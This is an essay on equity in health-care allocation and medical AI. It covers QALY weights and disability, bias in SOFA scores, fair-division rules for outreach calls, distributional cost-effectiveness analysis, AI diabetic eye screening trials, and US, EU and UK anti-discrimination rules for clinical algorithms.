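Many disabled people worry that a system that maximises quality-adjusted life years will give them lower priority. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients, each of whom will die without treatment and live ten years with it. One uses a wheelchair, and a survey of the public gives life in a wheelchair a weight of 0.8. Treating her yields 8 quality-adjusted years and treating the other patient yields 10, so the system lets her die. John Harris called this double jeopardy, because she is first disabled and then, for that reason, less likely to be rescued. The weights are also doubtful, because most people who answer such surveys are not disabled, and disabled people often rate their own lives more highly than others imagine.

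Defenders of quality-adjusted years reasonably reply that if life with paralysis counted as 1, an operation that prevented paralysis would be worth nothing, and a health service would have no reason to pay for it. Disabled people gain from a measure that counts the benefit of treating pain or restoring movement, so the weights have to stay in some form.

However, the reply doesn't show that quality weights should count when a hospital chooses whose life to save. A hospital could count every year of life saved as 1, whoever lives it, and use the weights only for improvements in health. The two patients in the example would then tie at ten years, and a lottery could decide between them. Feeling better would still count as a benefit for the patient with PSC. The drawback is that this method scores a drug that gives ten healthy years the same as one that gives ten years of severe pain. That matters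 a lot when comparing two drugs for the same person, but much less when choosing between two people who both want to live.

WHO worries about AI that bases decisions on predicted life span and quality-adjusted life years. An average over thousands of patients can help a health service choose between treatments. The worry seems justified mainly because a model that estimates these figures for each patient makes it easy to rank individuals, and the objection that such measures disadvantage disabled people is strongest when they are used that way.

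### Ventilators and vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states planned to use an illness score to allocate ventilators if they ran out. They usually chose the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. A higher total means a higher chance of death. In the nursing scheme, a high risk gets a patient help, but under these plans it generally counted against the patient because the aim was to save as many lives as possible.

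If patients with lower SOFA scores were given priority, overestimating a group's risk of death would make its members less likely to get care. Researchers who compared SOFA scores with deaths in US hospitals found that the scores did overestimate this risk for Black patients relative to white patients. For example, suppose that 40% of white patients with a score of 10 die, but only 32% of Black patients with the same score do. If 32% of white patients with a score of 8 also die, a Black patient with a score of 10 has the same chance of survival as a white patient with a score of 8 but gets lower priority.

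One likely cause is the kidney item, which uses creatinine. Someone with long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, gets points on this item even if the new infection has not harmed their kidneys. A hospital could recalibrate the score by race, or it could count only the recent change in kidney function. The second option seems better because it corrects the measurement for every patient with long-standing kidney disease without using race.

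Even a well-calibrated score would have ranked patients by their chance of survival, when it should have ranked them by how much a ventilator would improve that chance. A patient with a low score may be likely to survive with or without a ventilator. For this reason, the British liver score subtracts a patient's predicted survival without a transplant from their predicted survival with one.

Even a simple formula that makes no predictions can share out care unfairly. The ITU edition of WHO's guidance describes a medical institution in California that used a rules-based formula to allocate COVID-19 vaccines among its staff. Very few doses went to the workers most likely to catch the virus, while senior doctors at low risk came first. This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a formula gives points for age and for the infection rate in an employee's department. Trainee doctors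 are young, and if they rotate between wards they may have no department on file, so they score badly on both counts even though they spend their shifts with infected patients. A trial run would probably have revealed the problem in minutes if someone had checked which jobs were at the top and bottom of the list.

### A hundred phone calls

A health programme may have to divide help between groups as well as rank individuals. Suppose a charity sends health advice by phone to two groups of 100 expectant mothers each. Without a personal call from a health worker, 60% of the first group and 30% of the second follow the advice. A call raises a woman's chance of following it by 30 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second. The charity can make 100 calls, at most one to each woman.

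| Rule | Calls to first group | Calls to second group | First group following advice | Second group following advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Greatest total | 100 | 0 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| Greatest product | 25 | 75 | 67.5 | 45 | 112.5 |
| Help the worse-off group | 0 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 110 |

Ranking women by expected benefit sends every call to the first group. This gets the most women to follow the advice, but it doubles the gap between the groups from 30 points to 60. Ranking them by their risk of ignoring the advice sends every call to the second group, which is worse off. This narrows the gap to 10 points, but ten fewer women follow the advice. A prioritarian would still choose it if helping a woman in the second group mattered more than 1.5 times as much as helping one in the first.

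The product rule multiplies the two groups' results. If x calls go to the first group, the product is

(60 + 0.3x) × (50 − 0.2x)

which is largest at x = 25. Economists call this rule Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. It responds to relative gains. With no calls made, one call adds 0.5% to the first group's result and about 0.67% to the second's, so the second group gets calls first. At 25 and 75 calls the next call would add about 0.44% to either, and there is no reason to move one. The rule gives a middle answer without anyone having to choose a weight for the worse-off group. But choosing the rule is itself a choice of weight, just a less visible one, and a charity that used it would still have to explain why 45 women in the second group is right and 50 is too many.

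ARMMAN, a charity that runs phone-based health programmes for mothers in India, has millions of women enrolled but can make only a limited number of personal calls each week. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) explains that ARMMAN wants to give priority to women who engage least at the start, many of them from historically marginalised communities. Published work on its programme aims for equal engagement after the calls rather than an equal number of calls. Under that goal, a group that starts out less engaged could receive every call.

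Even if every woman in the second group gets a call, only 50 of them follow the advice. With more calls, say 150, a charity that aimed only for equal results would leave 50 unmade, because calling anyone in the first group would widen the gap. This is levelling down again, in a mild form, since helping the first group would take nothing from the second. Boehmer and Kreisel rule it out by requiring that everything available be given to someone.

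They then look for a rule that takes account of unequal starting points. Ordinary fair-division rules check whether anyone would prefer another person's share. The obvious change is to add each person's starting position before comparing. Person i, who starts at bᵢ and receives the bundle Xᵢ, has no complaint against person j if

bᵢ + uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ bⱼ + uᵢ(Xⱼ)

where uᵢ is the value that i places on a bundle. This is often impossible to satisfy, even in a looser version that ignores one item in j's bundle. In one of their examples, four identical items go to two people. One starts at 1 and gains 3 from each item, and the other starts at 10 and gains 10 from each. However the items are divided, somebody has a complaint. Deciding whether a fair division exists in a given case is also NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case.

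Their alternative lets the person who is behind catch up first. People take turns choosing items, but only those with the lowest starting position choose at first. Each other person joins once everyone already choosing has reached that person's level. In the example, the person who starts at 1 takes three items and reaches 10, and the fourth item can go to either person. The procedure is quick and anyone can follow it, whereas most liver patients cannot follow how their score is calculated.

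The rule can also reduce the total benefit. Those three items bring the first person a gain of 9 and would have brought the other person a gain of 30. The less a worse-off person gains from each item, the more items the rule gives them so that they can catch up. Some people will accept a smaller total benefit in return for equal results, and in the phone example the difference is only ten women. A gain of 9 instead of 30 is much harder to accept. The procedure also needs starting positions that everyone agrees on and that can be compared between people, which is easier for answered phone calls than for pain.

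Before choosing any of these rules, the charity should find out why a call does less for the second group. If those women share a phone with husbands who are out all day, calling in the evening might raise their gain from 20 points to 30. The total would then be 120 however the charity divided the calls, and giving every call to the second group would bring both groups to 60.

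## When is AI a fair use of a health system's money, and who gets access to it?

A charity that buys software to plan its phone calls has less money to pay the health workers who make them. The opportunity cost of the software is what that money would otherwise have achieved, and it varies enormously between countries. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, assume that £20,000 of spending by England's National Health Service buys one quality-adjusted life year. A £100,000 software licence would therefore displace care that would have provided five such years. For Malawi, *Distributional impact of the Malawian Essential Health Package* tests values between $37 and $116 for each year of healthy life that extra spending saves. A $100,000 licence there would displace care that would have saved between about 860 and 2,700 healthy years. The units and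 currencies differ slightly, but far too little to explain the gap. A tool that is good value in England could therefore be a serious mistake to buy at the same price in Malawi.

### Reasons for caution

In its guidance (ITU edition), WHO warns against "technological solutionism", the use of AI as a magic bullet for problems with social or economic causes. Enthusiasm for AI can draw money away from proven but underfunded treatments. Even a technology that works may not be worth its price. WHO gives the example of robotic surgery, which might improve results, but not by enough to justify the cost. Poor health systems also often buy equipment that nobody then uses, repairs or updates.

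Many AI tools don't suit the places that need them most. When WHO published its guidance in 2021, about 860 million people had no electricity, including 600 million in sub-Saharan Africa. About 1.2 billion women in low- and middle-income countries did not use mobile internet because they couldn't afford it or didn't trust it. Access is also uneven within rich countries. In the US, 60% of health facilities outside metropolitan areas lacked broadband. Language is another barrier if nobody pays for translation.

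WHO's concern about cheap diagnosis without treatment has a precedent. The International Council of Nurses told WHO that some countries already withhold certain endoscopic screening because so few patients could get surgery afterwards. This is reasonable for healthy people, who would gain little from screening except anxiety. It is harder to defend for people with symptoms, who might at least get pain relief. If a health ministry doesn't count its untreated patients, it also has less reason to train surgeons.

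### When refusing AI is unfair

The same guidance says that not using AI can be blameworthy if it leads to avoidable illness and death. People tend to expect machines to be perfect while forgiving human mistakes, and doctors may overrate their own skill. A tool's value depends on the alternative. A program that finds 80 of every 100 cases of a disease would make care worse in a hospital if it replaced specialists who find 90, but in a district where nobody looks for the disease, it would find 80 cases that are now missed. A regulator who kept it out of both places because it was worse than a specialist would protect the hospital's patients at the expense of the district's.

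*Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults*, a review of economic studies, found that 21 of 40 reported savings and another 17 reported that the tool was worth its cost. With 38 of 40 results favourable, some disappointing ones probably went unpublished. The savings came mainly from replacing or speeding up routine work, such as reading images. In poor countries, where wages are low, an hour of that work costs little, so the software saves less. The case for AI there rests mostly on providing care that people would otherwise not get, and that care needs extra funding.

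### Counting who gains and who pays

Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis adds up the health a programme produces and subtracts what the money would have produced elsewhere. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis does this separately for each social group, so that decision-makers can judge how the health is distributed as well as the total. Asaria and colleagues illustrate the method with England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts test kits to people aged 60 to 74.

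The analysis starts with everyone's health before the programme, when healthy life expectancy ranged from 60.2 years for men in the most deprived areas to 74.8 for women in the least deprived. The second step is to estimate each group's gain, which depended mainly on who returned the kit. Estimated uptake ranged from 38% to 73%. The third step is to subtract the opportunity cost, which is the health the same money could have produced elsewhere. The programme cost £72 million over the lifetime of a million people, equivalent to 3,600 healthy years at £20,000 each. The analysis divided this loss equally across the population, so a group with 10% of the people lost 360 healthy years.

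The analyst also has to decide which inequalities are unfair. Someone who thinks women's longer lives are nobody's fault can remove the difference between the sexes before measuring inequality. If one option then produces more health and less inequality, the choice is easy. Screening was harder to judge, since it improved health in every group but widened inequality on all 11 measures, because people in better-off areas were more likely to take the test.

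Asaria and colleagues compared two ways of raising uptake. A basic reminder sent to everyone cost £3.50 per person and raised uptake by 6 percentage points. A fuller letter, sent only to deprived areas and areas with the most residents of South Asian origin, cost £7 per person and raised it by 12 points. The universal reminder produced more health in total but left more inequality than the targeted letter did.

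To choose between them, an analyst needs a weight for inequality. One common formula turns an unequal distribution into the equal level of health that would be just as good:

equivalent health = [(1/n) × Σ hᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here hᵢ is the health of person i and ε measures aversion to inequality. At ε = 0 the result is the plain average, and as ε rises, the least healthy people count for more. If the richest fifth can expect 74 healthy years and the poorest fifth 62, a small gain for the poorest counts (74/62)^ε times as much as the same gain for the richest.

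*Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) estimated ε from an online survey that asked 244 people to choose repeatedly between a programme that favoured the richest fifth and one that favoured the poorest. The median answer implied an ε of 10.95, or a weight of nearly 7. About 82% would give up some total health to reduce inequality, including 27% who would accept smaller gains for the poorest to narrow the gap, known as levelling down.

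The weight reverses the verdict on the reminders. The table gives their gains in quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people.

| | Universal reminder | Targeted reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 4,000 | 3,850 |
| Adjusted with the survey's weight | 3,260 | 3,310 |

The targeted reminder becomes the better choice once ε passes about 8, a weight of roughly 4. Robson and colleagues cite an earlier English study that found an ε of 28.9, which makes a gain for the poorest worth about 166 times as much. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* reports that the United States has no established value and that earlier literature suggests 0.5 to 3.0. Those values give weights of 1.1 to 1.7, at which the universal reminder would be the better choice. Making analysts state their value judgement openly is an improvement,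 but anyone who dislikes the result can find a published ε that changes it.

Which option is best also depends on who loses the care that the money would otherwise have bought. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that they had no evidence for assuming the loss is shared equally, so they tested the extremes. If the healthiest group bore the whole loss, the targeted reminder was better than the universal one at an ε of 7. If the least healthy group bore it, screening without reminders was best at the same ε, and not screening at all was best at an ε of 30.

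The same thing could happen with AI. In an invented example, software that reads heart scans gives the richest fifth of a population 110 healthy years and the poorest fifth 40. The same money spent on other care would have given 100 healthy years.

| Who loses the other care | Net change, richest fifth | Net change, poorest fifth | Worth buying if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | +60 | −10 | below 6 |
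| Poorest fifth only | +110 | −60 | below about 1.8 |
| Richest fifth only | +10 | +40 | anything |

The total gain is 50 years in every row. A ministry using the English weight would buy the software only if the richest fifth lost the other care, while one using the American values would buy it in all three cases. Few ministries know which case applies to them, because budgets rarely record what a purchase displaced.

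Nobody seems to have published a finished distributional cost-effectiveness analysis of a medical AI tool. The method is still uncommon. In *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) found 28 eligible studies up to August 2025. The nearest digital example is *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among at Risk Populations*, a Canadian plan to analyse remote eye screening for people with little access to ordinary eye care.

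### Eye screening that reached more people

The best evidence that AI can widen access also comes from eye screening. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Early treatment can often prevent the blindness, but many patients never have the yearly eye examination. With autonomous AI, a clinic worker photographs the eye during a routine diabetes visit and the software gives a result without a doctor.

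Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye examination for diabetic retinopathy or a referral to an eye specialist plus some education about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had an examination, compared with 22% of the others. At the start, patients who had never had an eye examination were more likely to be Black, Hispanic or poor, so a method that reaches everyone in the clinic should help these groups most.

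The AI group reached 100% because patients had the examination before they could leave, an arrangement meant to spare families a second appointment and journey. Of the 25 patients whom the software flagged, 16 (64%) went on to see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but that 22% is a share of everyone referred, not of patients who had just heard that something was wrong. In absolute numbers, 16 people in the AI group and 18 in the other group saw a specialist. None of the 18 had the disease, while a retina specialist's review of the AI group's photographs implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients did, so the software sent fewer people with healthy eyes to specialists. At least one author is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes such a system.

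Evidence from ordinary clinics supports the same conclusion. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* followed more than 17,000 adults at Johns Hopkins Medicine in the United States. Between 2019 and 2021, testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the software than at those that did not. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at those without it. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and the pandemic began between the two measurements, so other differences between clinics may explain part of the gap.

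*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that screened 827 people with diabetes. The 275 who needed a referral either received the AI's result immediately or waited for human graders. Of those who received it immediately, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. For every 1,000 people referred, immediate results would bring roughly 119 more to the eye clinic, but 485 would still not attend. Men were considerably more likely to attend than women. *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* therefore rates the trial as reaching rural and older people but not women.

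Both trials measured attendance, and neither shows whether anyone kept their sight. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of another randomised trial in East Africa. Even a perfect test can't shorten the wait for treatment, and *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* lists the capacity to treat referred patients among the main constraints on this kind of screening.

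### Clinics that go without

At Johns Hopkins, Black patients gained only if their clinic had bought the software. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that US clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities lag behind others in adopting AI eye screening. A tool can therefore widen gaps across the country even if it narrows them inside every clinic that uses it.

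Fixed costs are probably one reason. US regulators first authorised the system with a desktop camera, which a clinic needs however few patients it has. If the equipment and training cost $20,000, a clinic with 2,000 diabetic patients pays $10 per patient, while a clinic with 100 pays $200. Tests are usually funded by paying for each examination, which suits the large clinic. To include the small clinic, a government would have to pay for the camera.

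Similar problems arise between countries, where the remedy can be technical as well as financial. The Health Policy Watch article *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* describes how health workers in parts of rural Africa can use AI-assisted ultrasound offline to find risky pregnancies, so that only women with such pregnancies have to travel to a distant specialist. In the article, Joyce Nabende, who heads the AI laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda, asks developers for models that run offline and on limited devices.

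### Licences and prices

On 9 July 2026, ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, released joint guidelines on AI and intellectual property in health. The chapter on access, WIPO's *Commercialization pathways*, suggests two main methods. The first is field-of-use licensing, in which a company divides the rights to one technology by disease or territory. It can sell a program itself in rich countries and license a local manufacturer or distributor to supply it in poorer ones. The second is differential pricing, in which a company charges poorer health systems less for the same service.

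Differential pricing makes sense because opportunity costs differ so much between countries, but the discounts would have to be very large. If Malawi paid a tenth of the $100,000 licence price, the licence would still displace between 86 and 270 healthy years, compared with five in England at full price. The chapter sets no target price, and the guidelines are not binding.

WIPO also favours cloud delivery, in which the program runs on the company's computers and hospitals use it over the internet. Hospitals then need less equipment, and the company can charge each customer a different price without giving away its model. But hospitals depend on their internet connection and on the company staying in business, and patients' data may leave the country. WIPO acknowledges these problems and suggests offline versions, local data storage and clear commitments to keep the service running.

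WIPO's main example of success is Qure.ai, an Indian company whose software looks for tuberculosis and other diseases in chest X-rays. The company works in more than 90 countries, serves about 15 million patients a year, and has raised roughly $125 million from investors and $8 million from the Gates Foundation. This shows that a company can build a business on the needs of poorer countries. WIPO thinks Qure.ai's most valuable secrets are probably its collections of images from populations that Western data sets leave out. If so, patients in poorer countries supplied much of what makes the product valuable, and the company is free to keep those images to itself.

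### Whose data, and what in return

At WHO's Executive Board in early 2026, many low- and middle-income countries raised fears that foreign companies would collect their data, train AI on it and sell the products back to them at a profit, according to Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over ‘Data Sovereignty’*. Cameroon, speaking for the African region, called for strict ethical governance. Barbados rejected "donor-funded surveys" and wanted health data treated as a "national asset" under local control. The European Union put more weight on common standards, with WHO leading the work.

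A country that gives a company its health data loses bargaining power, even though it still has the data. It then has little left to trade for a lower price, and WHO notes in its guidance that companies may use such data without offering suitable products to the people who supplied it. Asking each patient for consent does not solve this, because a single patient can't negotiate a discount for a health service.

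National control gives power to governments, which may not share the benefits with patients or respect their privacy. And if a country withholds its data, foreign models will probably work less well for its people, much as a minority that withdraws its records from a hospital may get worse predictions. Perhaps the most promising arrangement is for a company that trains on a country's scans to agree in advance to supply the finished tool there at cost and to report how well it works on local patients. The July guidelines mention low-price commitments and the sharing of performance data, but do not make either a condition of using the data.

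WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards* (2026), the report before the Board, promises support for local ownership of data but does not say what a fair return would be. The Board is due to receive a draft strategy for 2028 to 2033 in January 2027.

### How African planners pursue equity

Officials in health ministries will decide much of this. *How do high-level African directors of policy and planning operationalize health equity?* surveyed 42 of them in 18 countries in 2022. The survey was not about AI, and most of the people invited did not answer, but it gives some idea of how such officials might judge a purchase.

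Of the 41 respondents who answered the question, 37 said their departments considered health inequity or acted on it. They described directing services to particular groups, adopting laws and policies meant to give everyone access, consulting the people affected, and using health data to find neglected districts. Free care was common, and in one country the state paid 90% of the cost of caesarean sections. Only a few respondents mentioned involving the public directly.

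Several of them complained that donors follow their own priorities instead of the government's, and one wrote that non-communicable diseases such as diabetes "do not interest donors". If that is typical, donors are unlikely to pay for the use of AI with the best evidence on access. AI for tuberculosis has a better chance of funding. The Global Fund, a large international donor, and Google's charitable arm are already backing a tool, still in pilot stages, that checks the sound of a patient's cough for signs of the disease.

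Officials also said that they lacked data on inequities, and the indicators they mentioned mostly counted how many people a service reached. By that standard, AI eye screening would look successful once everyone had been photographed, even if some patients then waited years for treatment. A ministry could avoid this by counting how many of the people the software flagged were treated in time, with separate figures for each district and for women and men.

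## Do the commitments change what developers and hospitals do?

A principle becomes an obligation when a particular person has to do a particular thing by a certain date, and somebody else can check. Kidney medicine has tried both voluntary change and binding rules. Health systems were free to adopt the 2021 equation without race, and they have done so inconsistently. OPTN required transplant programmes to give back the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the old equation, and thousands of people got time back. This comparison slightly overstates how well rules work, because OPTN runs the waiting list and could see what happened to it, while few regulators can see inside hospital software.

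### The American duty to look for discrimination

The main US rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these include triage flowcharts as well as software. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

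Searching by input can miss biased tools. The algorithm that predicted cost didn't use race, so a hospital would have had to examine it only because it used age and sex. An X-ray model that infers race from the image has no race input, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to its use. The rule also sets no numerical standard for "reasonable efforts", so a hospital could probably comply by keeping a list of its tools, reviewing each one and recording what it changed, without meeting any particular fairness metric.

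In October 2025, a federal court struck out the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026). It is harder to tell whether anyone will enforce it. The American College of Radiology reported that HHS had taken down several online compliance resources and gone through a large reorganisation, which made its intentions less clear.

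In July 2026, HHS (2026) also ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, an older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that those regulations had prohibited conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as conduct with a discriminatory purpose. With software, the effect usually matters more. For example, there is no sign that anyone meant the cost algorithm to pass over sick Black patients. The July rule left the separate section on decision tools unchanged, but HHS seems unlikely to pursue unintended racial effects vigorously under that section when it no longer pursues them under Title VI.

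### The label that US developers can soon leave off

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with the software. These "source attributes", often called a model card, include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Several concern fairness, such as whether the model uses race and what its developers did to make its output fair. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the requirement covered any tool that had learned relationships from training data, whatever its purpose or level of risk. But it only required disclosure, so a developer that reported a large gap between groups had still complied.

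In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that removes the model card and ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December. ONC kept them while scaling back much of its original plan. The proposal would have dropped 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The final rule drops 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

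ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the anti-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but replies that the cards' main readers were the committees that buy and check software. Some public comments made the same point, and a large majority of all comments opposed the removal. The reply is convincing, because a committee needs to read a card only once to avoid buying an unsuitable tool. Many of these tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's device review.

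Section 1557 still requires hospitals to find out which of their tools use race or sex, but from the end of December ONC will no longer require developers to give hospitals this information.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on developers. Most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. Hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent staff to oversee it.

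Checking for bias often requires data on ethnicity or disability, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must then limit access to the records, not share them, and delete them once the bias is corrected. This eases the conflict between privacy and monitoring, but a developer that has deleted the records can't use them to check next year's version. The permission also doesn't help where nobody recorded the information, as at the Bern hospital whose data lacked ethnicity.

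The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, a developer selling to a hospital in December 2026 does not yet have to comply.

In Britain, an independent review of equity in medical devices, including pulse oximeters and AI, reported in March 2024. Its chair was Margaret Whitehead, whose definition of inequity WHO drew on. The review's recommendations are not binding in themselves, but the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including National Health Service hospitals, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier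 had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse.

A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool without checking it would presumably be in the same position as the police. But the duty is to consider equality, not to achieve it, so a hospital that tested the tool, found a gap and had good reasons to go ahead could still comply.

### A sepsis model from purchase to monitoring

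Checklists partly fill the gap between principles and law. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Duke University's health system tested one checklist on a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. HEAAL covers eight decision points in the life of a tool, with 37 procedures for an existing tool and 34 for a new one.

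After the first trial, the data scientists asked for instructions to "seek approval from" particular people instead of to "engage" them. This is an improvement because it is easier to check whether a patient representative gave approval than whether they were engaged. The project manager found HEAAL manageable but said that it took substantial effort, which is a problem for a hospital with dozens of tools and no data scientists. In earlier interviews with 89 people, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, the team found no consensus on how to assess a tool's effect on inequities, so the checklist doesn't rest on expert agreement about the best test.

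The hospital would start with the published study of the sepsis model. If the study follows TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for prediction models, it describes known health inequalities, what the developers did about fairness, and how the model performed in important groups. FUTURE-AI, a guideline from an international group of experts, recommends that developers identify likely sources of bias, collect the patient characteristics they need for testing, and correct the biases they find. Neither document sets a maximum gap in performance between groups.

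For sepsis, the hospital should most carefully check the outcome the model is trained to predict. If staff take longer to order blood tests for children whose parents need an interpreter, the records will show those children's sepsis starting later than it did. A model trained on these records may then warn too late, yet appear accurate when developers test it against the same records.

For the purchase contract, Runquist offers sample clauses, along with an equity checklist to use before buying and a tiered approach for small hospitals. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the contract and requiring them again with every update. The hospital should also secure the right to test the model on its own patients and to leave the contract if the vendor can't fix a serious gap. A large hospital group can probably get these terms, but a rural hospital with one willing supplier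 may have to take what it is offered, so the federal requirement mattered more to the rural hospital.

JustEFAB, a 2023 guideline by Melissa McCradden and colleagues, includes a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but staff don't act on the scores. The results in the table are invented. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data.

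| Children with sepsis | Cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter needed | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| Interpreter needed, one hospital | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Interpreter needed, ten hospitals together | 400 | 280 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

A hospital testing alone can't tell whether it has found a serious inequity or nothing, but ten hospitals could if they pooled their results. A developer with hundreds of customers is usually best placed to organise this, so leaving the test to each hospital makes it less informative as well as more expensive.

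Once the sepsis model is in use, staff should record which alerts they overrode and what happened to the children. Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which companies use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare should pay for a treatment, shows why such records matter. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Medicare pays the companies partly from the savings on denials. The public learned about the pilot's problems from records that a digital rights group obtained through a lawsuit. An overall reversal rate can't show which patients were affected most, so the sepsis log should also note who needed an interpreter.

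### What hospitals and researchers do

A 2025 analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of a 2023 survey of US hospitals found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. In a later federal survey, the share testing for bias in 2024 was about three-quarters. Neither figure measures how good the tests were. The increase came before developers had to supply model cards, although hospitals may have been preparing for them. Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals are more likely to have an untested model used in their care.

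A lack of training seems to hold researchers back more than unwillingness does. Most of the 73 respondents in *From Awareness to Action* would give up some accuracy for fairness, but 79% reported little to moderate familiarity with algorithmic fairness. About 70% had few or no opportunities to learn about it, and nobody named in-house training as a source of information. Formal assessments were rare. The respondents all worked on public health in the Netherlands, which has good data and a public register of algorithms, so researchers in many other countries may be worse prepared. But the sample was small and not random, so it can't show how common any of this is.

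Frameworks for governing AI in health systems often contain little information on how to implement them. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) searched 10,175 records and found 19 such frameworks. Although 17 discussed ethical principles or values, only two scored above 3 out of 7 for implementability, which covers feasibility, barriers and the resources required. Both were written for individual organisations, which suggests that advice is more practical when its writers know who will carry it out. WHO's 2021 guidance scored 3 for implementability, and its 2024 guidance scored 2 despite an overall score of 77%. These scores measure the information in each document, so a framework with a low score may still have been followed.

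Guidance on evaluating AI has a similar weakness. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks and found that 88% were aimed at research rather than clinical use. Only about 11% both required tests on independent data and considered how those data were collected. About 16% covered predictive values or calibration, which a hospital needs in order to know what a score means for its own patients.

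UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* summarises a 2026 report by WHO's European office on a five-week online discussion among people who work with health AI, from 105 countries. Participants thought that the main obstacle to responsible AI was the weakness of the institutions meant to govern it, and that these institutions must sometimes be willing to delay or reject a tool. Academics were the largest group, and people who study governance may be inclined to see it as the problem, but the hospital surveys support the same conclusion.

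### A cover for inaction, or preparation for rules?

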